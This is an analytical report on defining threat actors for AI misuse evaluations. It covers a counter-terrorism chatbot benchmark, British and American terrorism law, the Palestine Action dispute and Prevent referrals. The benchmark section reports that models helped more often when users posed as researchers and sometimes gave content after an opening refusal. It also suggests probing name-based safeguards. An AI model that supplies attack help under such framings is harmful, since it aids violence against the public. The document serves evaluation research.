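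The list also fits some motives better than others. Small terrorist cells often pay for their own cheap plots and employ nobody, so lower labour costs may hardly matter to them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) discusses two other lists, designed for terrorists and other violent groups, which favour technologies that are simple, easy to obtain and useful for several purposes. Nobody has validated either list empirically. The paper adds considerations that a profit-seeking criminal could mostly ignore, such as whether a technology fits the group's beliefs. A jihadist group that claims religious authority may lose legitimacy if supporters learn that a chatbot wrote its sermons. Fear of surveillance may also deter groups.

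These worries don't stop everyone. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers found extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. An organisation's leaders may worry about legitimacy while its supporters use whatever is convenient, so one adoption estimate shouldn't cover both.

### The label "terrorist"

The word "terrorist" usually implies a particular kind of aim. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* says that terrorist organisations seek publicity, legitimacy, intimidation, recruitment and polarisation. All of these depend on frightening, persuading or recruiting people who are still alive. Evaluators often use the word more loosely, as shorthand for anyone outside a government who wants to kill many people.

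An omnicidal actor, someone who wants to kill everyone, might not count as a terrorist under some legal or academic definitions, because they have no need to influence an audience. But an evaluation of catastrophic biological risk should consider exactly this kind of actor.

The difference in motive affects most of the behaviour a profile would describe. A political movement has a strong reason to avoid a pathogen it can't control, because the disease would also kill its supporters, whereas an omnicidal actor would be attracted by the lack of control. The movement may want to claim responsibility, while the omnicidal actor gains nothing from a public statement. Threats of retaliation may deter an organisation that wants to survive, but they do little to deter someone who wants everybody dead, including themselves. The omnicidal actor also has no followers who might object to the use of AI.

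People who want to kill everyone are presumably very rare, but one success could do far more harm than any attack with a limited political aim. An evaluator who takes the word "terrorist" literally might study past organisations, conclude that hardly any would release an uncontrollable disease, and leave the scenario out. That omission could be a mistake even if the conclusion about past organisations is correct.

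Groups with political aims can also be interested in weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, although Glazzard and colleagues note that it has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. So evaluators writing a profile shouldn't assume that everyone with a political cause will avoid mass killing.

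It is safer to define the actor by the harm they intend, for example "a person or group outside any government that intends to kill at least 1,000 people". The evaluator can then add whether the actor needs survivors, wants publicity or expects to live. "Terrorist" is still useful when the political aim matters, such as in a test of whether a model helps with recruitment.

### A test of willingness

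Motive matters more directly when evaluators test what a model is willing to do. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The non-profit's director, Adam Hadley, describes the method in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026).

The organisation drew up a taxonomy of about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. It put requests to 27 models, 23 of which anyone can download, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single text message, with no follow-up and no attempt to get around a refusal. The testers framed each request in three ways: the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

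Graders recorded whether the model refused and whether its answer gave uplift. To judge uplift, the testers used an automated agent to run equivalent web searches, then compared the model's answer with what a competent person could find in a comparable time. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also had to consider accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help anyone.

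Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift by this standard. Models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A test that only looked for a refusal at the start would have counted those answers as safe.

Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was identical. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had found a similar effect with hacking questions, where GPT-4 answered 99 per cent of the neutrally worded versions but only 68 per cent of those that revealed the attacker's intent.

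The models had the same knowledge under every framing, so the jump from 17 to 42 per cent can only be a change in willingness. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish what the models are capable of. A model can refuse a request it could answer correctly, or comply and get the answer wrong. Some 43 per cent of responses weren't outright refusals, but only about 32 per cent of all responses were usable, so roughly a quarter of those answers were no real help. Hadley recommends scoring willingness and uplift separately for this reason.

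"Uplift" also has a narrower meaning here than in a human trial. The graders compared a response with search results, and nobody tried to use either, so the finding doesn't mean that a third of terrorists would succeed, or even get further, with a model's help. The figure is a share of responses, and most of the models could have contributed to it, so it also doesn't mean that "about one-third of AI chatbots", as DW put it, might help terrorists.

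The choice of models also affects the overall compliance rate. Two of the 27 models had been altered to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests and all the answers were usable, leaving these two out would lower the overall rate from 32 to about 27 per cent, which is still high. Comparisons between individual models are less reliable, because each model gave only about 90 responses, or three or four for each type of misuse.

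Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users can rephrase a request or keep asking. That is plausible for a patient user, but a longer conversation can also reveal harmful intent. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes a chatbot that refused to say where to buy knives because the user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. The 26 types of misuse may also be easier or harder to get help with than the ones left out. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism's press release for the benchmark, reports that models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. With differences this large, a different selection could have noticeably changed the average.

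The press release also describes the benchmark as the first built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. That claim seems inconsistent with *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,840 prompts to test whether models produce extremist content and grades the answers by how dangerous they are. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, has political violence and terrorism as one of its three subjects. Tech Against Terrorism's more distinctive contribution is to compare answers with what a web search would provide.

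The three framings show why a threat actor definition should record what the actor wants separately from what the actor tells the model. Even an actor with no skill or money can pose as a researcher. If a red team always states an intent to kill people, it is simulating an unusually open attacker, and the refusal rate it measures will probably overstate how often the model refuses attackers who hide their motive.

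### Whether terrorism needs its own category

Hadley wants developers to evaluate terrorist misuse as a separate category. Nathan Heath makes the same case at greater length in *Closing the Gap* (2026). Heath, who runs an AI safety start-up and has worked as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared the main safety frameworks of those two companies and Google DeepMind. None treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area. Nor does the EU's Code of Practice, which covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

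Heath argues that terrorists already use AI for recruitment and planning, and that their activities span the existing categories. He says terrorism gets few regular tests and little formal preparation because it has no category of its own. He recommends recurring red-team exercises with outside specialists, a system for sharing intelligence about how terrorists use AI, and permanent staff and funding in government bodies.

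One objection to a separate terrorism category is that developers already sort misuse by type of harm, and a pathogen is equally dangerous whoever releases it. Heath concedes that existing frameworks cover related dangers such as CBRN weapons and cybercrime, and that OpenAI's framework names terrorists among the actors who might seek CBRN weapons. A separate category could duplicate that work. If a model helped a novice make a nerve agent, the developer would have to report the same result under both chemical weapons and terrorism, perhaps against different thresholds.

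Sceptics also doubt that the problem is large enough to justify the effort. Glazzard and colleagues think AI mostly makes terrorists more efficient at what they already do, and that hostile states and organised criminals may pose greater AI risks. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes likelier ones, such as propaganda, only moderately worse. These are reasons to give terrorism a smaller budget, but they don't show that the present categories already cover it.

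The categories leave a gap, but much of it concerns the type of harm rather than motive. A shooting, a stabbing or a vehicle driven into a crowd is neither a CBRN attack nor a cyberattack, and knives and firearms were among the subjects that models refused least often in the benchmark. Developers could fill this gap with a category for conventional attacks on people. It would cover both a school shooter with no political aims and a member of Islamic State, so evaluators wouldn't have to decide which of them counts as a terrorist. This would help because, according to Heath, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "extremism" in the safety reports where they say they tested for it.

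Heath's argument is stronger for activities that are harmful mainly because of who is doing them. Translating a speech, editing a video and setting up a fundraising page are ordinary requests, but they become support for terrorism when the speech, video and money belong to a terrorist group. Categories based on how dangerous the answer is will miss this. For recruitment, propaganda and finance, the definition has to include the actor's aims or affiliation, and the test has to give the model or the developer's monitoring staff some evidence of them.

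## What counterterrorism policy shows about naming adversaries

Evaluators who test whether a model helps with terrorist recruitment or fundraising have to decide which organisations and causes count as terrorist. Governments have mainly dealt with the same problem in law by naming groups, describing an ideology or describing conduct, and disputes over each approach show where it tends to fail.

### How Britain bans a group

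Proscription is a legal ban on a named organisation, which makes membership or support a crime. In Britain the power comes from the *Terrorism Act 2000*. In February 2025, the Home Office's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* listed 81 groups banned under the Act and 14 in Northern Ireland banned under earlier laws. A new ban usually goes through these steps:

1. **Assessment.** Officials and police from several departments review the evidence about the group and advise the Home Secretary.
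2. **Legal test.** The Home Secretary must believe the group is "concerned in terrorism", which means that it commits terrorism, prepares for it, promotes or encourages it, or is otherwise concerned in it.
3. **Discretion.** The Home Secretary then decides whether a ban is proportionate. The published factors include the nature and scale of the group's activities, the threat to the UK and to British people abroad, and the group's presence in the country.
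4. **Parliament.** Both Houses vote on the order.
5. **Offences.** Once the order is in force, it is a crime to belong to the group, invite support for it, or express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether this encourages others to support it. The maximum sentence for these offences is 14 years in prison.

The group, or anyone the ban affects, can apply to have it lifted. The Home Secretary has 90 days to decide, and an applicant who is refused can appeal to a special commission.

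The list names groups, but the criteria for listing them are conduct and purpose. Terrorism means using or threatening serious violence, serious damage to property or certain other dangerous acts. The purpose must be to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Because any such cause qualifies, the same list can include a Greek anti-American group and Somali jihadists.

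A ban lets police act against an organisation as well as its individual members. According to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), counterterrorism police told ministers that charging individual activists did not address a group's planning, leadership and funding. Once a group is banned, its money can also be seized.

Naming groups does not cover a person who belongs to none, and it suits some organisations poorly. In July 2026, for example, Britain used a separate law on state threats to designate Iran's Revolutionary Guard and a Russian military intelligence unit (Solicitors Journal, *New threats to national security identified*, 2026).

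### Groups that rename themselves or split

The British Islamist group Al Muhajiroun emerged in 1996, and its leader publicly disbanded it in 2004. It re-formed that year as Al Ghurabaa and the Saved Sect, and the government banned both in 2006. By 2014 ministers had added nine more names for the same organisation to the ban, including Islam4UK, Muslims Against Crusades and Al Muhajiroun itself. They added a twelfth, the Islamic Thinkers Society, in July 2026.

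The law deals with unlisted names better than a simple list would, because prosecutors can use such a name if they prove that the organisation is "for all practical purposes the same" as a banned one. In 2024, a court convicted the preacher Anjem Choudary of directing Al Muhajiroun and encouraging support for it through the Islamic Thinkers Society, two years before that name was added to the list.

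Even so, the official list can lag years behind a group's use of a new name. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Security Minister relating to Name Change Orders* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament, describes another of the July additions, The Resistance Front. It has operated since 2019 as an alias of Lashkar-e-Taiba, which Britain banned in 2001, but the alias was added to the list only seven years after it first appeared.

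Splits are harder to deal with because a splinter group may be a different organisation. Britain banned the Egyptian jihadist group Ansar Bayt al Maqdis in April 2014. Ajnad Misr, which the Home Office believed was a splinter of that group, needed a separate ban in November.

A name can also stay on a list for too long. In 2017, Britain listed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist group, as an alias of al-Qaeda. HTS's leader became president of Syria after his forces overthrew the government in December 2024. Britain took HTS off the list in 2025, and the government's announcement, *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*, gives closer engagement with the new Syrian government as a reason. The list therefore reflects foreign policy as well as danger, so an evaluator who treats it as a ranking of threats will misread it.

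### The dispute over Palestine Action

Palestine Action, founded in 2020, damaged the British premises of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and of businesses the group linked to Elbit. Officials began considering a ban in February 2025, and the Home Secretary had accepted their recommendation by mid-May. She confirmed the decision on 20 June, hours after activists broke into an air force base and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The ban took effect on 5 July.

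Officials knew of no ban before Palestine Action's that was based on serious damage to property. They classed three of the group's raids as terrorism, one on a Thales factory in Glasgow in 2022 and two on Elbit companies in 2024. Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, challenged the ban in court. She did not contest the finding that the group was "concerned in terrorism", so the case has been about whether those raids justify banning the organisation and any expression of support for it.

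Ammori won in February 2026. The High Court held in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that the Home Secretary had broken her own policy by counting the extra police powers as a reason for the ban. It also found the ban disproportionate, because very few of the group's activities amounted to terrorism, the ordinary criminal law could deal with those, and the ban severely restricted free speech and protest.

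The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 15 June. It held that the Home Secretary could consider the practical benefits of a ban, and that courts should give weight to her judgement on national security. It described the group as a covert organisation with secret cells and an escalating campaign that put the public at risk of injury. The judges accepted that the ban might discourage lawful support for the Palestinian cause, but considered it justified.

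The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November. It had not ruled by 3 December, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). The ban has remained in force throughout.

Much of the argument depends on what people count. The Straits Times' *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (2026) reports that, according to Ammori's lawyers, officials classed only three of 385 actions over five years (0.8 per cent) as terrorism. But the Home Secretary's officials had also told her that 28 of 158 actions since August 2024 (18 per cent) caused significant damage. The figures cover different periods and use different thresholds, so they don't contradict each other.

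The percentage of a group's actions that count as terrorism is also a poor measure of how dangerous the group is. If Palestine Action had sprayed graffiti on another 385 buildings, that percentage would have halved without making anyone safer. In one of the three raids, an activist fractured a police officer's spine with a sledgehammer. But we can learn little about most of the group's supporters from the number of serious raids.

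Police have arrested more than 4,000 people for supporting Palestine Action since the ban. Many had only held a sign reading "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). The Supreme Court has to decide, in part, whether the law caught them wrongly. Whatever it decides, an arrest for holding a sign is not evidence that someone can or will attack anybody.

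Home Office statistics show more than 3,600 of these arrests by June 2026, all resulting from one change to a list. They make up over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 11, 2001, so an evaluator who built a profile of "the typical terrorism suspect" from the full set would be describing protesters as well as plotters.

Supporters of the ban say it protects people the group had begun to target. Jewish News' *JLC and CST permitted to intervene in Palestine Action Supreme Court appeal* (2026) quotes two Jewish organisations that told the court the campaign had spread from Elbit to Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses. This is a serious argument for stopping the attacks, but a weaker one for arresting people with signs, unless banning support also makes attacks less likely, as the government's advisers expected.

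On 3 December, after the hearing, a jury convicted eight activists of criminal damage and burglary over one of the three raids, and six of them also of violent disorder. Both sides can cite the verdict. These are ordinary offences, which supports the High Court's view that other laws were available, but the police had argued that such convictions leave the network behind the activists intact.

UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a new group, People Against Genocide, says it smashed equipment at another defence company. Similar tactics alone would not bring the group under the existing ban on Palestine Action. Prosecutors would have to prove that it was the same organisation under another name, or ministers would have to ban it separately.

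### How "associated forces" entered American law

A definition can also broaden without any change to its text. Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Grimmett (2006) sets out the law's history in *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*. The law lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured the people responsible. It doesn't name al-Qaeda or any other group, and it doesn't mention associated forces.

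The United States began using the phrase "associated forces" to decide whom it could detain. A 2004 Pentagon order set up hearings for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. It applied to people who were part of or supporting the Taliban, al-Qaeda or "associated forces" fighting the United States or its partners. The Obama administration later relied on the same idea to attack groups in several countries.

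The legal argument was that the Authorization put the United States in an armed conflict, and that the law of armed conflict allows a state to fight anyone who joins the enemy's side. But according to a Congressional Research Service memo, to count as an associated force, a group must cooperate with al-Qaeda or the Taliban in some way, "not just share similar goals, objectives, or ideologies".

That is a fairly strict conduct test on paper, but outsiders could not check how officials applied it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government could attack "associated" groups but not merely "affiliated" ones, and it kept the list of which groups were which classified. In 2013 the Pentagon defended the secrecy partly by arguing that groups could gain credibility from being on the list. The White House published the main names in December 2016.

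The United States held Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from China, at Guantánamo on the theory that he was linked to a Uighur group associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He had been there for six years when a federal appeals court found in *Parhat v. Gates* (2008) that the evidence for this theory was inadequate, partly because the court couldn't assess the reliability of the anonymous claims in the government's documents.

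The phrase was hard to apply to Islamic State for a different reason. The group grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda disowned it in early 2014 and the two fought each other. The administration first cited the president's constitutional powers to justify attacking Islamic State, and later cited the 2001 Authorization too, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Action Against the Islamic State* describes. It reasoned that a group already covered by the law remained covered after splitting from its parent organization. Critics replied that a group fighting al-Qaeda could hardly be its ally.

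Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* objects that the concept let the government fight new groups without asking Congress. The objection is strong, because the 2001 vote was about the people behind one attack. But the law needed some way to cover successors, because otherwise al-Qaeda could have evaded it easily by setting up a new organisation under another name. The failure was that no one outside the government had to approve each addition, and for years the public could not see the full list.

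### Britain's 2024 definition of extremism

Governments also define adversaries by their beliefs. In March 2024 the British government redefined extremism as promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms, to undermine or replace British liberal democracy, or to deliberately create an environment in which others can do either.

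The definition was meant to help ministers and officials decide which organisations to refuse to fund, meet or otherwise legitimise. It created no new crime. The government argued that extremists had exploited official contacts to gain influence, and that hatred against Jews and Muslims had risen since the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Because the definition was based on ideology, officials could use it to avoid a group that had broken no law and so could not be proscribed or prosecuted.

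Michael Gove, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the government would assess several organisations against the definition. He named two far-right groups and three Muslim organisations, and the Muslim organisations denied that they were extremist. The dispute immediately shifted from the definition's wording to the groups he had named.

Civil liberties organisations feared that the definition would chill lawful speech and give ministers a way to discredit their critics. The archbishops of Canterbury and York warned that it could disproportionately target Muslims. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, objected that it moved the focus from what people do to what they think, and worried about the lack of safeguards for groups that ministers labelled extremist. Three former Conservative home secretaries warned against using the issue of extremism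 for political advantage before an election.

The government had a reasonable answer to some of these objections. Refusing to meet a group is much milder than prosecuting it, and ministers need some way to choose whom they meet. But the label can still do harm, because banks, universities and employers may adopt it without the limits on its use.

The definition also leaves out people who are violent without a coherent ideology, such as the teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. Such wording causes problems in other countries too. *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the UN Human Rights Committee has criticised vaguely worded laws against "extremism" for allowing governments to criminalise associations.

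### The review that preferred behaviour

A new government took office in July 2024 and ordered a quick review of extremism policy. The think tank Policy Exchange published leaked extracts in January 2025. The Home Office officials who wrote the review recommended basing the policy on "behaviours and activity of concern" instead of on particular ideologies. Their examples included violence against women, spreading misinformation and conspiracy theories, and a fascination with gore or extreme violence.

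This approach could catch a dangerous person whose beliefs are confused, and officials would not have to decide which ideology a person belonged to. It would also treat similar behaviour alike, whatever the cause behind it.

Ministers rejected the recommendation, saying that Islamist extremism, followed by far-right extremism, was still the biggest threat and that ideology would remain central to the government's approach. MI5's caseload partly supports them. In October 2024 its director general said that about three quarters of its counterterrorism work concerned Islamist extremism and about a quarter the extreme right. But that figure covers people MI5 had already decided to investigate, so it can't show how many threats investigators miss when they search by ideology.

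Policy Exchange also objected that a behavioural definition could overwhelm officials with people who were not extremists. Huge numbers of people repeat a conspiracy theory at some point, and hardly any of them attack anyone. This objection is strong against the review's broadest examples but much weaker against narrower behaviour, such as threatening a school or looking for a weapon after making a threat.

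The Terrorism Act also tends to widen in scope. Its definition of terrorism starts with serious violence or damage. An organisation that only encourages such acts is also "concerned in terrorism", and since 2006 encouragement can include glorifying past attacks. Since 2019, an individual can commit an offence by recklessly expressing an opinion that supports a banned organisation. Each extension has a plausible purpose, but someone who commits this last offence may be several steps away from any violence.

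Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, argues that the Court of Appeal has now matched an already broad law with broad ministerial powers. The number of people a conduct definition covers therefore depends heavily on who applies it and how closely others check their decisions, as well as on its wording.

### What evaluators can use

The three approaches have different uses and different errors.

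| Approach | What it made possible | Whom it missed | Whom it may wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named group | Prosecuting members and supporters, seizing money | People with no group, new splinters | Peaceful supporters |
| Ideology | Refusing contact or funding without a prosecution | Violent people with no clear beliefs | Lawful groups with unpopular views |
| Conduct | One rule for very different causes | People who haven't yet shown the conduct | Harmless people who share a common behaviour |

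Tests of propaganda, recruitment and fundraising still need to name adversaries, although the history of Al Muhajiroun might suggest avoiding names altogether. Evaluators can leave names out of tests of biological uplift, where they add nothing.

Evaluators can account for outdated lists by requesting the same recruitment message for Al Muhajiroun, for the Islamic Thinkers Society and for an unnamed group with the same aims. If a model refused 90 per cent of the requests with the old name but only 30 per cent of those with the new one, its safeguard would depend on recognising a name. Evaluators should also include a group that has come off the list, such as HTS, to see whether the model refuses harmless requests about Syria's government.

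Any terrorism list used in a benchmark needs a date and a country. Suppose a benchmark counts writing a leaflet in support of Palestine Action as helping terrorists. In June 2025, neither Britain nor the United States had the group on its terrorism list. By August 2025 only Britain did, and a year later both did. The UK Supreme Court could change the group's status in Britain again. A model's safety score might therefore rise or fall between two runs of the benchmark even if its replies stayed the same.

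Ideological labels cause the most trouble when evaluators use them to decide who is in scope. If evaluators report that a model "helped extremists" in 20 per cent of cases, readers will argue about who counts as an extremist before they consider the model. Labels cause less trouble when evaluators use them only to vary the test cases. A test of violent propaganda should include jihadist and neo-Nazi examples, because a model might handle one much better than the other. Evaluators can report those results separately and describe what they asked the model to do in each case, so readers can use the findings without accepting a general definition of extremism.

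Conduct is usually the best basis for an evaluation because it connects the actor to a specified harm. The earlier example of "a person or group outside any government that intends to kill at least 1,000 people" is hard to apply too broadly, since it clearly excludes a protester with a sledgehammer. The threshold also excludes someone planning to kill 900 people, but it makes the definition's limit clear.

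A definition based on conduct covers more actors and requests with each verb evaluators add, as when "carries out an attack" becomes "carries out, prepares, promotes or supports an attack". If a model complies with 2 of 100 requests to plan an attack and 60 of 100 requests for posts that praise one, a combined rate of 31 per cent would hide the difference. Evaluators should report planning, preparation, encouragement and support separately, and explain any later change to the categories.

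Evaluators should also be careful with phrases such as "and similar groups", which can extend a definition to groups it doesn't name, as "associated forces" does. If new groups are likely to appear, the definition should say what makes a group similar, who decides, and where that person records the decision. For example, it could include a successor that keeps the old group's leaders and money but exclude a group that only shares its opinions.

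### When a profile is used on real people

An important limit of the comparison with counterterrorism law is that a wrong legal label can take away a person's liberty, while a wrong threat profile mainly makes a test result less accurate. That inaccuracy can still be serious, because a company might release a dangerous model after testing it with the wrong people in mind.

Evaluators therefore have more freedom than lawmakers. They can describe someone who has never existed, or assume the worst about an actor's motive without evidence against any real person. Their description can also fit any number of harmless people. Millions of people have a biology degree and some savings, but a profile that mentions both may still be a good guide to recruiting participants.

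The same profile would be a bad way to decide which users to ban. Suppose a company has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. A screening rule that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else would still flag about 100,000 harmless people, or roughly 1,100 for every plotter it catches. The rule might be useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but not for closing accounts automatically.

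Once a profile affects real users, it raises the same questions as the Palestine Action case, such as how serious the conduct is and whether a milder response would work. Users also need a way to challenge mistakes. British law lets banned organisations appeal, but only after the ban. Ammori argued that Palestine Action should have had a chance to respond beforehand, but both courts rejected this.

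A company deciding whether to ban a user usually has less reason than a government facing an attack to act without a hearing, because it can restrict the riskiest functions while it investigates. It should base any ban on what the user asked for and did. A degree in biology, an unpopular opinion or a resemblance to the evaluators' imagined attacker is not enough to justify one.

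## Defining actors with no fixed group or goal

Diffuse actors are loose networks or unaffiliated individuals with no stable membership, leadership or goal. Some are individuals with no cause they could explain. Others move through online networks whose members, leaders and aims change from month to month.

An ordinary actor profile, such as "eight hackers with $100,000 who want ransom money", is a poor fit for actors with no fixed group or goal. A member of a loose network might work with seven strangers this week and alone the next, so the group size would be right for only a few days. The $100,000 may belong to one member who does not intend to share it. And someone who starts out extorting money may go on tormenting victims to impress their friends, so a test that ends with the ransom payment would miss part of the harm.

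A person's aim might change while they use the model. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* warns that long conversations with a chatbot could turn a vague grievance into a firmer intention, with no recruiter or organisation involved. This opinion piece, by the founder of a company that sells threat detection, doesn't show how often this happens. But if it does happen, a profile that fixes the motive before the first prompt won't account for the change.

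### Three referrals before Southport

A British case best shows the problem with looking for a clear cause. In July 2024, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Between 2019 and 2021, his schools had referred him three times to Prevent, the government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Counterterrorism police, who assess each referral, never passed his case to Channel, a panel of police, council, health and education staff that offers support to people who agree to take it.

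The Home Office's *Prevent Learning Review* reconstructs the decisions from police records.

| Referral | What the school reported | Why police closed the case |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, when he was 13 | Exclusion from his previous school for carrying a knife, searches about school shootings | No counterterrorism concerns, other agencies already helping |
| February 2021 | Social media posts that worried another pupil | Posts not relevant to terrorism |
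| April 2021 | A search about a London bomb, a passionate interest in the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | An interest in history and current affairs, no extreme views |

Days after the first referral, police arrested him for attacking a pupil at his old school with a hockey stick while carrying a knife. In their assessment, police noted that he had some capacity for violence, reportedly had a list of people he wanted to hurt, and had apparently called the Manchester Arena bombing a good thing. Under "ideology", they wrote only that it was unclear whether he had one.

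Officers visited him, partly to find out. He said the school had taken his searches out of context, and the officers saw no sign of extremist views. Police then closed the case, with no record that the Prevent team had ever received his search history or the results from his devices.

The independent reviewer found that the officers had mostly followed procedure but should have sent the case to Channel. He thought the first decision had depended on whether the boy had an ideology. For example, the assessment listed no grievances, although the notes described his anger about being bullied. The Shropshire Star (2025) reported that security minister Dan Jarvis told MPs the government accepted all 14 of the review's recommendations.

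The officers did already have a suitable category. In June 2019, less than six months before the first referral, the heads of Prevent at the Home Office and in counterterrorism policing had written to staff about people with "mixed, unclear or unstable" ideologies. The letter gave examples of people who:

- follow several extremist ideologies at once, even contradictory ones
- switch from one ideology to another
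- hate a particular kind of person but identify with no cause
- are obsessed with massacres without targeting any group
- want to belong or feel a sense of duty, and have no strong beliefs

Staff were to consider such people for the same support as committed believers. The letter gave a good reason for concern, reporting that in 2017–18, 8 per cent of people referred over Islamist or right-wing extremism got help through Channel, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with mixed or unclear ideologies.

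The fourth example describes Rudakubana fairly well, but the letter made no difference to his case. The reviewer notes that some people found the letter ambiguous, and he couldn't establish whether the officers knew about it. An evaluator who adds "motives may be mixed or unclear" to a profile could have the same problem, because the phrase has no effect unless the evaluator also uses it to decide what to test.

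Hindsight may have made the decision look easier to the reviewer than it was for the officers. He knew about the murders, couldn't interview anyone, and calls his own judgement of the first referral "highly subjective". Channel is also voluntary, so nobody can know whether a referral at 13 would have prevented an attack at 17. But *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport*, a journal article, notes that officials had also decided that the man who committed the Plymouth murders in 2021 posed no terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology.

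### What "no ideology" includes

Prevent introduced new categories in April 2024, a few months before the Southport attack. Its categories for people without a clear ideology now include no identified ideology, no ideology but some other susceptibility to radicalisation, several ideologies with none dominant, and a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks.

People with no fixed group or goal make up most of Prevent's referrals. Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025. According to LBC, 56 per cent had no identified ideology and 3 per cent (353) had several with none dominant. Another 8 per cent had a fascination with extreme violence. Islamist extremism also accounted for 8 per cent, and extreme right-wing concerns for 20 per cent. The share with a clear, dominant ideology fell from 73 per cent in 2017 to 30 per cent, according to the National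 Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*.

Prevent counts people whom somebody has worried about enough to refer, and publicity after Southport probably changed whom teachers and others worry about. *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (The National, 2026) reports that referrals for a fascination with violence fell from 286 in one quarter to 183 in the next. The Home Office thinks this may be because schools were closed for the summer. The number of potential attackers would not have fallen by a third over the same months. Changes in referrals therefore don't show that ideology matters less than half as much to attackers as it used to.

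"No identified ideology" also covers people with no political beliefs, people whose beliefs were unknown to the teacher filling in the form, and people who pose no threat to anyone. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) attributes the high number to people whose views are not yet fixed. That may be partly right, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that only 7 per cent of these referrals led to Channel support, one of the lowest rates for any category. Many of the people referred may have had nothing to do with terrorism.

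An evaluator should record "none", "several" and "unknown" as different answers in an actor's profile, because they call for different tests. A test of whether the model writes jihadist propaganda is irrelevant to an actor with no ideology, but if the actor's ideology is unknown, the evaluator should test more than one.

British officials still disagree about how far to widen Prevent. A 2023 review of the programme insisted on a clear ideological element. According to a summary in The Political Quarterly, *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) examined the Southport murders and the Islamist assassination of the MP Sir David Amess, and proposed changing the law to include people who are fascinated by violence but have no apparent ideology. The Children's Commissioner for England (2026) argues that the present system does not work for children in this group. The Southport reviewer thought that,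 without firm limits, a wider scope could bring everyone with complex needs into Prevent.

Nobody has settled those limits. Officials can count the people in this category, but in 2026, more than two years after it was introduced, the National Audit Office found that the Home Office and counterterrorism police had no shared view of when someone fascinated by violence should qualify for Channel.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

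The FBI calls some of the same people "nihilistic violent extremists", which it defines as people who commit crimes because they hate society as a whole and want to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Under this definition, they also act for political, social or religious goals and often exploit vulnerable people, including children.

The best-known example is 764, a network that a Texas teenager started in about 2021 and named after part of his postcode. Its members befriend vulnerable children online and then blackmail them into sending sexual images, hurting themselves or abusing others. 764 is part of the Com (short for "community"), a much larger and looser collection of online communities. The FBI divides the Com by activity into hacking, extortion and offline violence, and notes that the parts overlap.

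Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, reports that members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two of the most successful cybercrime groups, also belong to nihilistic extremist groups. Neves tracks extremists for the company Moonshot and wrote the article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. A profile of "a hacker who wants money" would describe such a person accurately only some of the time.

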